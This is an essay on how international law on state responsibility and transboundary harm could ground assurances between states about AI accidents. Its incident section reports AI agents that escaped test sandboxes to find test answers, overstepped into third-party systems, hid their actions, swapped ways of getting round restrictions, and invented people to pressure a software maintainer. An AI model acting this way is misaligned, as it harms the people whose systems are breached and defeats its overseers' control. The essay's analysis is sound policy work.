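# State responsibility for AI accidents across borders as a basis for assurances between states

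## What would an assurance against AI accidents promise, and what law does it rest on?

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation to another state and what it then owes. Courts have applied it to mined straits, seized embassies, dammed rivers and factory fumes. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer source of such disputes. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by acting on computers without a person approving each step, can do damage in a country far from its developer's even if nobody meant any harm. Such accidents can come from malfunctions, from "rogue" agents that escape their operators' control, or from "misaligned" systems, whose goals differ from those their makers intended. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a test environment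 and broke into another company's platform.

The law on such accidents matters for a bargain that several writers have proposed. A handful of states produce frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and the others might agree not to develop it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) takes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one model and proposes access to advanced AI chips as a key incentive to take part. An earlier draft, *IAEA Solution* (2022), describes the trade more generally as "some technology sharing in return for some restraint".

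Chips do not protect a state from AI accidents. A state that gives up frontier development (a forgoing state) remains exposed to the mistakes of the states that continue (frontier states) because, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out, the risks of advanced AI are not confined by geography. Without its own programme, the forgoing state has probably also lost some of the expertise it would need to see an accident coming. It therefore has reason to ask for a promise about accidents as part of the agreement.

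### Two different promises

The more familiar promise is about attacks rather than accidents. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, so that its adversaries would have less reason to take extreme preventive action. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls commitments of this type "sovereignty guarantees", such as a commitment not to deploy powerful offensive capabilities that would threaten others.

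A government can keep a promise not to attack by choosing not to. A promise about accidents is harder to keep, because a government with no hostile plans may still supervise its AI companies badly, and a neighbour's hospitals or power grid may fail as a result. Other states will want to know how well the government oversees firms that it may not own or direct, whereas for a promise not to attack they want to know what it has built and what it means to do with it. In the first hours after a network goes down, the victim may be unable to tell an accident from an attack, so a quick and honest warning about an accident also makes the promise not to attack easier to believe.

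An accident assurance, then, is a promise by a frontier state about unintended harm that its AI systems cause abroad. It has four parts:

1. Prevention: the state takes care that AI systems developed or run on its territory do not cause significant harm elsewhere.
2. Warning: when something has gone wrong, or is about to, it tells the states that may suffer.
3. Assistance: it helps them to stop the harm and recover, for example by shutting a system down or sharing technical knowledge that only the developer has.
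4. Repair: it makes good the damage, or sees to it that someone does.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) found that research on responsible AI has advanced a good deal on identifying and preventing harm but much less on repair, including compensation and the allocation of liability, especially when the harm crosses borders.

### When an accident is a state's wrong

A forgoing state would want to know how much of this it could already demand without a new promise. The starting point is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN expert body that codifies and develops international law. The articles are not a treaty. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). They bind states to the extent that they reflect custom, meaning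 practice that states accept as law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between consenting states, has described at least the rule on state organs as customary.

Under Articles 1 and 2, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, meaning any action or omission that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not generally require intent to harm or actual damage, though a particular obligation may. Because intent is not generally required, the law can cover accidents. But the articles do not set out what states owe one another, so an injured state has to point to another rule, in a treaty or in custom.

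Suppose a company in state A runs an AI agent that maintains its customers' computer systems. The agent goes beyond its task, enters the network of a hospital group in state B and disables that network for three days. Nobody in A wanted this to happen. What would B have to prove to hold A responsible?

According to the International Law Commission, a state acts only through human beings, so B cannot treat the agent as an official of A. B must find the people who launched the agent, ran it or failed to stop it, and ask whether they acted for A. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Partnership on AI post published by Just Security, also concludes that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state.

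Attributing the intrusion to A would be easy if one of its ministries had run the agent. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ, from the central government down to a local authority, as the conduct of the state. This holds even if a machine carried out the last step, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes for weapons that a state's own organs field. A could hardly plead that the agent had ignored its instructions, since Article 7 makes a state responsible even for officials who disobey theirs. B would still have to identify an obligation that the intrusion breached. The most likely candidate is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. The ban on coercive interference fits an accident badly because coercion is usually deliberate.

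In the example, though, the operator is a private company, and the conduct of private persons is not as such the state's. The exceptions in the articles are narrow. Article 5 covers bodies that the law of the state empowers to exercise governmental authority, and only while they exercise it. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as conduct of the state but whose ticket sales do not. If an AI company decided visa applications for A, Article 5 would cover that work, but it would not cover maintaining customers' computers, which is ordinary business.

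Article 8 attributes to a state the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The threshold for control is high. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the ICJ declined to attribute all the conduct of the contra rebels to the United States, which had financed and supported them heavily. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. By that standard, subsidies, cheap electricity or a large government contract would not make an AI developer's conduct attributable to state A. Ownership alone would not either, because the International Law Commission treats even state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise public powers or the state uses its control to bring about the particular result.

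Accidents are even harder to attribute to A, because Article 8 does not cover conduct that was only incidental to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control", which is close to a definition of a rogue agent. But if a ministry had effective control of the company's operation, the conduct would still be attributable to A even if it breached a particular instruction. To show this, B would have to prove that A was running this deployment. Evidence that A supported the company or benefited from its work would not be enough.

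Under Article 11, a state can acknowledge private conduct after the event and adopt it as its own. The ICJ found that Iran did this when its government endorsed the militants' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. Approval without adoption is usually not enough. A state can adopt even conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets, so A could choose to adopt the hospital accident as its own. It has no duty to do so and, without a promise, little reason to. Adoption would settle only attribution. B would still have to show that the intrusion, now treated as A's conduct, broke one of A's obligations.

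These rules are only the default, and the International Law Commission allows for a state to take on more responsibility by giving "a specific undertaking or guarantee". A frontier state could therefore agree to answer for the AI companies on its territory as if they were its own organs. It could do this without a treaty, because states can bind themselves by unilateral declaration, as France did when it undertook to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A state breaches only obligations that bind it at the time, so the promise would cover only accidents that happen after it takes effect, unless the text provided otherwise.

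### The state's own failure to take care

Without such an undertaking, B's best claim is based on A's own conduct rather than the company's. The standard example is again the seizure of an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the private individuals who seize it, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. There is little difficulty in attributing such a failure to the state, because legislators, regulators and police are all state organs, and their omissions are attributable to the state just as their acts are.

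The ICJ reasoned this way in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to the passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a state may be responsible if it has failed to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit greenhouse gas emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. Just Security extends this reasoning to AI, writing that states "arguably" owe a duty of care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed in their territory, and that the duty covers malfunction as well as misuse.

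On this basis, B must first identify the obligation that A breached. The most plausible is the no-harm principle, the customary rule that a state must take care that activities under its jurisdiction do not significantly harm other states. B must also show that A knew or should have known of the danger. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Albania was responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and gave no warning. Finally, B must name a reasonable step that A could have taken but did not, such as requiring tests before deployment or ordering a shutdown on the first day. A could not defend itself by pleading that its statutes gave the regulator no power over AI companies, because a state cannot rely on its internal law to excuse a breach.

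The standard of care here is due diligence, which means reasonable effort with no guarantee of success. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result, which a state breaches whenever the promised outcome does not occur. Duties to prevent an event are usually obligations of conduct. The International Law Commission reads them as requiring all reasonable or necessary measures, without a warranty that the event will not happen. DAC Beachcroft's *A starting point, but not the final word* similarly summarises the climate opinion as a test of the measures taken, not of the result.

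B would have a much easier case under an obligation of result, because it would need to show little more than that an agent run in A had disabled its hospitals. If the obligation were one of conduct, A could answer that it had licensed and inspected the company and acted within the hour, and that the agent failed anyway. Most of the evidence about A's conduct would be in A, in the regulator's files and the company's logs.

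Courts can blur the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. In Colozza v. Italy, a case about a man tried and sentenced in his absence, the European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result and still asked what more Italy could have done. But the distinction is useful when drafting an assurance, because the assurance's four parts can impose different kinds of obligation. No government could honestly guarantee that no accident will ever happen, so prevention will almost certainly remain an obligation of conduct. Warning could be an obligation of result. If A had promised to notify B within 24 hours of learning of an incident, B could tell whether A had kept its promise by knowing only when A learned of the incident and when the message arrived.

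To obtain compensation, B must also prove causation. According to HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world*, the ICJ held that responsibility can exist without proof of causation, but that reparation (restitution, compensation or satisfaction, such as an apology) depends on a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. In a claim about poor oversight, the wrongful act is A's omission, so B must show that proper oversight would have prevented or shortened the outage, not only that the intrusion can be traced to the agent.

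International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) separates this factual test from a legal one, which asks whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Just Security sees a gap in foreseeability, since agents may behave in ways that nobody predicted. That worry is real but perhaps overstated. Although A may have had no means of foreseeing an intrusion into these hospitals on that day, it could well have foreseen that agents with access to networks sometimes enter systems they should not. Each publicised incident makes it harder for A to plead ignorance of that general danger.

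A real case may also be harder for B than this example. Allinson (2026) observes in *State Responsibility in Crisis* that the law grew out of disputes in which one state injured another and the link between conduct and harm was fairly direct. If a model were trained in one country and run on servers in a second for a customer in a third, B would have three possible respondents. Each would be responsible only for its own failures and could blame the other two.

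### When nobody did anything wrong

Suppose finally that A's oversight was good and the agent disabled the hospitals anyway. B has suffered the same loss, but A has committed no wrongful act and owes no reparation. The other possible basis for a claim is international liability, a duty to compensate for harm even when the state has broken no obligation. B would then have to prove the harm and its cause, and the quality of A's oversight would be irrelevant.

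It is doubtful that states owe any such duty in general. CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law, presents liability without fault as existing law, but the history of the ILC's work suggests otherwise. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, relates that the ILC made liability for lawful activities a separate topic in 1978, and that a proposal for strict liability of the state itself met opposition because the activities were lawful. Julio Barbosa, who led the work at the time, then proposed that the operator should bear liability without fault and the state should be liable only for a failure of due diligence. Pemmaraju led the same project from 1997, so this account is the better guide to what B could expect. Under present law, B should assume that if A was careful, A owes it nothing for the three days.

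A promise of repair could change that. Under the International Law Commission's scheme, a state that has a duty to compensate for lawful conduct commits a wrongful act if it fails to pay. If A had promised to make good any significant harm from AI systems run on its territory, the accident itself would still not be a breach. B would have to show that the agent ran in A, that it caused the outage, and what the outage cost. A would then be in breach from the day it missed the payment.

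## Which AI accidents have already crossed borders?

One of the AI accidents that companies and governments disclosed between July and September 2026 certainly crossed a border, another very probably did, and several more may have. None did as much damage as the hospital outage imagined above. Agents copied data, took passwords and in one case deleted records, but there is no report of a hospital or power grid going down.

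In nearly all the real incidents, a developer or an outside examiner was testing the agent, often without the safeguards that the public versions carry, whereas the agent in the hospital example was working for a customer. An assurance limited to AI products on the market would not have covered the incidents that began in testing.

Harm counts as transboundary only if one state suffers it from an activity carried out in, or controlled from, another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all US companies, so it is usually clear who controlled the activity, even if the servers that ran the agent were in another country. The main uncertainty is where the victims were.

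### The Australian health portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

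The recorded harm is slight. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far pointed to no wider compromise of the agency's network. Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) reports that Albanese also warned, without confirming it, that three other government websites "may be impacted". These were early findings, and much of the detail came from OpenAI's own review.

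Australia did not detect the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the email the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and had confirmed the weakness in the portal by 15 September. Three months passed between the breach and the day the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it, and the Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of that delay, after OpenAI had sent its email.

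According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts" before it notified the government. This could account for some of the four weeks between 12 August and 10 September, but it does not explain why the company sent the first notice to a public inbox. OpenAI could also have sent a provisional message in mid-August without waiting for the full facts, which would have let the agency repair the portal and search its records four weeks sooner.

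### The German wiki

The evidence for the second case comes mainly from outsiders. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), agents started taking over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, in May. They made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. The documented harm is a website full of unwanted text and the moderator's lost time.

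Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Their evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is circumstantial but fairly strong. About half the agents had given themselves names suggesting a link with the company, and much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly afterwards.

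Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to respond to the findings before reading them. The story became public on 4 September. Four days later, Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reported that the case had led the company to admit its incident reporting needed to improve.

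This case very probably crossed a border. A German-language site need not be in Germany, but Reuters calls this one a German website and places the activity there. *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a later Reuters story published by KSL, mentions "a host of other sites", so the agents may have affected other countries too.

### Hugging Face

The July break-in that Penningtons described is the most serious of the OpenAI incidents, but it probably did not cross a border. The victim was Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had reached a limited set of the company's internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking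 whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, though Reuters reported that the agents had gone unnoticed for more than a week. It did not know whose agents they were. Its disclosure refers throughout to an "attacker", and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models, which had left a test environment to search for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had therefore treated an accident as an attack for most of a week. A private company could tolerate that mistake, but a defence ministry in the same position might have had to decide on a response before it learned that the intrusion was an accident.

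The incident was also larger than the first announcements suggested. OpenAI later reported that its models had used four accounts on four other services. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and found, according to KSL, that roughly 700 agents had acted as a coordinated swarm and had often tried to hide what they had done.

Neither company has said where the affected systems were. Hugging Face is a US company with French founders and an office in Paris, and it may rent servers in several countries. If the servers were in the United States, most of the harm was domestic, and another state could complain only if the agents had reached its residents' data. The founders' French nationality would not make this a harm to France.

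### Test runs at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were supposed to be closed off from the internet, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed that they were not.

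The harm in these cases is better documented than in the others:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code online for about an hour, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further into its infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

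On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which the first review had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reports finding no other case as serious as these four.

The September report also revised the July one. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July report had not mentioned. The July report was quick and, as far as one can tell, honest, but a government that relied on it alone would have underestimated the harm and misjudged the cause.

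Anthropic has named neither the victims nor their countries. It would be a little surprising if all 15 systems that ran the code and all 9,000 scanned targets were in the United States. But that is only an inference, and no foreign government could base a claim on it. There are good reasons to keep a victim's name confidential, but if the developer tells only the victim, the victim's government may never learn of the incident.

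Meta has disclosed less. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reported on 6 August that one of Meta's models had reached the internet during a test, also by Irregular, and had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta's initial statement did not identify the company or the country, but Meta promised a report after completing its investigation.

### A government's own test

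In one case, a government was running the agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* covers a test that it ran 122 times in late July on several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

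In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

Legally, this case is the reverse of the Australian one. A foreign victim would have little difficulty attributing the conduct to Britain, because AISI is a state organ, but would have no damage to claim for. The report does not give the nationality of the people the agents approached, but GitHub, the code-sharing platform involved, is a US company, so there was probably some effect outside Britain. The models were also American, so a victim might have had questions for the US government as well as the British one.

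### How long the victims waited

| Incident | Began | Developer or tester knew | Victim knew | Public knew | Did it cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 11 September | 23 September | Yes |
| German wiki | May | weeks before 4 September | by June, from the edits | 4 September | Very probably |
| Hugging Face | July | by 21 July | by 16 July, from its own monitoring | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Uncertain |
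| Anthropic, first three | from April | 24 July | 27 July or later | 30 July | Uncertain |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September | Uncertain |
| UK government test | 25 July | 28 July | by 4 August | 4 August | Likely, but no harm found |

Most of the delay in notifying victims came before the developers knew what had happened. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the breach, and up to 54 of those days had passed before the company's security team recorded the incident. Anthropic took only three days to start notifying its first three victims, but some of them had been compromised since April. The first two it reached had noticed nothing.

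So a promise to warn promptly after learning of an accident would have shortened Australia's wait by about a month and the waits of Anthropic's victims by a few days. Monitoring the agents while they ran would have helped more. AISI stopped its runs three days after the first unsanctioned action, within an hour of a security alert. That alert came from general network monitoring rather than from a system built to supervise the test.

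It also matters whose knowledge triggers a promise to warn another state. Australia's first warning came from a company, which sent it to a public inbox. If the United States had promised to pass on what it knew, and OpenAI had told it nothing, the promise would not have helped Australia in August.

### What governments did about it

Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach in New York on 23 September, while attending the UN General Assembly. The same day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News. The Council discussed AI and international security in general. Albanese discussed the Australian case separately with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and at a press briefing.

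Albanese told reporters that the breach was "obviously unacceptable", and that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it and had done so in an unacceptable way. He said the investigation would also ask why Australian government systems had missed the intrusion. In the remarks quoted by ABC News and Reuters, he did not accuse the United States of breaching international law or ask anyone for compensation.

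On 1 December, Information Age listed only domestic consequences. The Australian government had set up a taskforce, its agencies had carried out a "rapid review", and the incident had strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. Australia publicly treated the breach as a problem between a government and a company, though it may have raised the matter with Washington in private, as allies often do.

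Within a week of Albanese's announcement, OpenAI had apologised and promised its own Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). An apology from the US government could have counted as reparation, but OpenAI's apology committed no state to anything.

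## What does international law require of a state whose territory is a source of harm?

Australia took up the Medicare breach with OpenAI, so nobody had to work out what the United States might have owed. A claim against the United States would have depended on the no-harm principle, which goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration over smoke that crossed from Canada into the United States. The two governments would have argued about how serious the harm had to be, how closely the United States should have supervised its AI companies and what it should have told Australia.

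### The smelter at Trail

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada ran a lead and zinc smelter in Trail, British Columbia, on the Columbia River about seven miles north of the US border. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), which reproduces the awards in the dispute, records that the company built two 409-foot stacks in 1925 and 1927 and greatly increased production. The smelter's sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to about 10,000 in 1930. Wind carried sulphur dioxide from the smelter down the valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees.

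A farmer, J. H. Stroh, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that its fumes were causing damage and paid a number of farmers. In Canada, it had settled such claims by buying the land or the right to send smoke over it. *The Trail Smelter Case Re-examined* (van de Kerkhof, 2011) explains that the company could not do the same in Washington, because a 1921 state law barred foreigners from owning land there. The farmers could not sue either, because a Washington court had no jurisdiction over a Canadian company and the Canadian courts were closed to them. They turned to their congressmen, and in 1927 the US government took up the complaint.

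The two governments first asked the International Joint Commission, a standing US-Canadian body, for a report. In February 1931 the commission unanimously recommended $350,000 for all damage up to 1 January 1932. It included no compensation for local businesses' lost trade, according to the United Nations summary of its report. It also advised the company to build plants that would turn some of the sulphur into acid.

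The settlement failed over future damage. The commission had defined damage to exclude occasional harm from fumes that crossed the border in unusual weather, and the United States would not accept that limit. The company built acid plants, and emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, partly because business was bad, but they had doubled by 1935. In February 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing. After two years of negotiation, the governments signed a convention in Ottawa on 15 April 1935.

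Under the convention, Canada paid the $350,000 for the years before 1932. A tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman would decide whether the smelter had done further damage and what Canada should pay for it, whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, what operating rules it should follow, and what compensation those decisions called for. The tribunal had to apply US law on similar problems as well as international law.

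### What the tribunal decided

In April 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage between January 1932 and October 1937. The award included $16,000 for timber, and the rest was for farmland and other land. The sum was small because the tribunal rejected most of the claim. It found no proof of harm to livestock or to property in the nearest town. It called the losses of shopkeepers whose customers had grown poorer "too indirect, remote and uncertain". It also refused to make Canada pay for the US government's investigations.

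Much of the argument was about causation. The American experts blamed the fumes for the dying trees, while the Canadian experts blamed insects, drought and fire. The tribunal thought both sides might have overstated their case and relied heavily on automatic gas recorders that the two governments had installed along the valley. Once satisfied that the fumes had caused damage, it was willing to estimate the amount, since an exact calculation was impossible. In the earlier hospital example, the nearest equivalent to those recorders would be the AI company's logs, which state B would not have.

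The tribunal did not yet know enough to write permanent rules for the smelter, so it ordered a trial period at Canada's expense, and scientists studied the valley's air for three years. In its final award of March 1941, the tribunal found that the smelter had caused no damage since October 1937. It also stated the rule that made the case famous, that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause injury by fumes in the territory of another, if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

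Both conditions came from the US Supreme Court. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air or water pollution, so it drew on the Court's decisions in disputes between American states. In a case about sewage in New York Bay, the Court had required a threat "of serious magnitude" and clear and convincing proof before it would restrain one state at the request of another. The tribunal saw no reason to apply a lower standard to the United States' claim against Canada.

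The operating regime that followed was more technical than a typical judgment. Tables set the smelter's hourly sulphur limit at between zero and eleven tons, depending on the season, time of day, wind and air turbulence. If the recorder between the smelter and the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for 40 minutes in the growing season, with the wind in the wrong direction, the company had to cut emissions by four tons an hour. If the air was also too still to disperse the gas, it had to shut the smelter down. The company sent monthly summaries to both governments, whose investigators could inspect the smelter at any reasonable time. After 1942 either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, a small panel of scientists would decide.

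The United States had also asked for automatic payments whenever the recorders' readings passed a set level, but the tribunal refused because it thought this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily. It did provide that Canada's side would owe compensation for any future damage, even if the smelter had followed every rule of the regime, once the two governments had agreed how to handle such claims. This is much stricter than the due diligence that the no-harm principle requires today.

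### What does the award prove?

Lawyers cite Trail Smelter as the origin of the no-harm principle, but Canada had accepted responsibility before the tribunal met. The tribunal wrote in its 1938 award that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, and it declined to decide whether the fumes would have violated US sovereignty without the convention. By 1941 it had heard a great deal of argument about the general duty to protect other states, but it noted that Canada had not questioned the principle, so it never had to uphold the principle against a state that denied it.

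John Read, who represented Canada in the case, later doubted that it was an ordinary dispute between states. In a passage that van de Kerkhof quotes, Read points out that the subject "did not directly concern the two governments" and that no American was claiming against the Canadian government. Another possible reason for doubt is that the tribunal relied on American precedents because the convention required it to.

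In 1941 the Trail Smelter tribunal held that Canada had a duty, "apart from the undertakings in the Convention", to keep the smelter's conduct in line with international law, so it clearly thought the duty existed independently of that treaty. The ICJ now treats the award as the first recognition of the duty to prevent transboundary environmental harm. But much of the award's authority comes from that later acceptance, and the award settles less than its reputation suggests. The tribunal never asked whether Canada had supervised the company carefully. It also held Canada responsible "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", as if a private company's acts were Canada's own, which would be hard to justify under the 2001 rules on attribution without Canada's consent.

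Because Canada accepted responsibility in advance, the tribunal only had to decide what damage had occurred and how to prevent more. It did not have to resolve attribution and fault, which would be the hardest part of any AI claim. That may make the case more useful to a state negotiating an accident assurance.

### From fumes to a general duty

The next step came from a case about naval mines rather than pollution. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 because nobody could have laid them without its knowledge and it had warned no one. The court ruled that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

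Corfu Channel added the element of knowledge and made it easier to prove. Control of territory does not by itself show that a state knew what was happening there. But the court recognised that this control often prevents the victim from getting evidence, so it allowed Britain to rely on inference and circumstantial evidence if these left no room for reasonable doubt. State B would want to cite this passage because it has no access to State A's files.

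Two political declarations, neither of them a treaty, then gave the duty its modern wording. Under Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which a UN conference on the environment adopted in 1972, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their "jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration of 1992 repeats this almost word for word, adding that states may follow their own development policies as well as their environmental ones. In both declarations, the words "or control" extend the duty to activities that a state controls outside its territory.

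In 1996 the ICJ declared that the general obligation of states to respect the environment of other states was "now part of the corpus of international law". The court was answering a 1994 question from the UN General Assembly about whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. It stated the obligation in a sentence or two and did not find that any state had breached it. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) nevertheless calls harm prevention the central rule of international environmental law, and later judgments have repeated the 1996 wording.

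The ICJ applied this duty in Pulp Mills (2010), where Argentina objected to mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. The state must both adopt suitable laws and be vigilant in enforcing them. The court also said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project could do significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had not notified Argentina as their river treaty required, but that Argentina had failed to prove unlawful pollution.

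Between 1941 and 2010, the duty became broader but weaker in one respect. It expanded from fumes to environmental damage in general, and the threshold fell from "serious" to "significant" harm. But the flat prohibition in Trail Smelter became a duty to make proper efforts to prevent harm. Today, Canada could defend itself by showing that it had regulated the smelter well, an argument the 1941 tribunal never considered.

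### The steps a careful state must take

The ILC's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) give the most detailed account of those efforts. Like the ILC's separate 2001 articles on state responsibility, they are not a treaty and bind states only where they match customary international law.

Suppose a company wants to build a chemical works in state A, a few miles upstream of state B. The articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The chemical works clearly qualifies, but whether an AI system does is a harder question, which the next section discusses. The harm can be to people, property or the environment, and the two states need not share a border. Brunnée and Schrijver point out that the articles do not protect the high seas themselves,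 though they do protect another state's ships there.

The definition of risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. It includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. A factory that regularly leaked a little solvent into a river could qualify, as could one that was very unlikely to explode but would poison a city if it did. According to the ILC's commentary, "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The articles do not cover negligible risks.

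If the works does carry such a risk, A has to act in roughly this order:

1. Authorisation. The company may not build or run the works without A's permission. The same applies to a major change in an existing activity. If the company breaks the conditions, A must respond, if necessary by withdrawing the permission.
2. Assessment. Before deciding, A must have an assessment of the harm that the works could do in other states.
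3. Notification. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm to B, A must tell B in good time, hand over the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for an answer before it decides.
4. Consultation. If either state asks for talks, the two must try to agree on preventive measures that strike an "equitable balance of interests".

If A stays silent and B has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, the articles also allow B to request notification. A must then either notify B or explain why it sees no need. A may withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, but it must cooperate in good faith and share what it can. That exception could remove much of the duty if the activity were strategically important.

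To balance their interests, the two states would weigh the risk and the means of reducing it against the value of the works to A. They would consider whether the works could still cover its costs with better safeguards, and how much each state was willing to pay towards prevention. If B tolerated similar works on its own side of the border, it could hardly hold A to a stricter standard. The tribunal in Trail Smelter cited a Swiss case with the same logic, in which one canton complained about a shooting range in another. The Swiss court refused to require more precautions for ranges near the boundary than for those in the interior.

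If the talks fail, A may still authorise the works, as long as it takes B's interests into account. The articles deliberately give B a right to be informed and heard, but no veto. Pemmaraju reports that a principal aim of the 1996 draft was to facilitate activities that mostly benefit society, despite their adverse effects. A separate question is what B could do if A skipped a step but no harm had yet occurred.

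### What makes the standard stricter

Due diligence has no fixed set of requirements. The fullest recent account of it is the ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The opinion concerns greenhouse gases, but the court drew much of its account from earlier cases on rivers, roads and the seabed.

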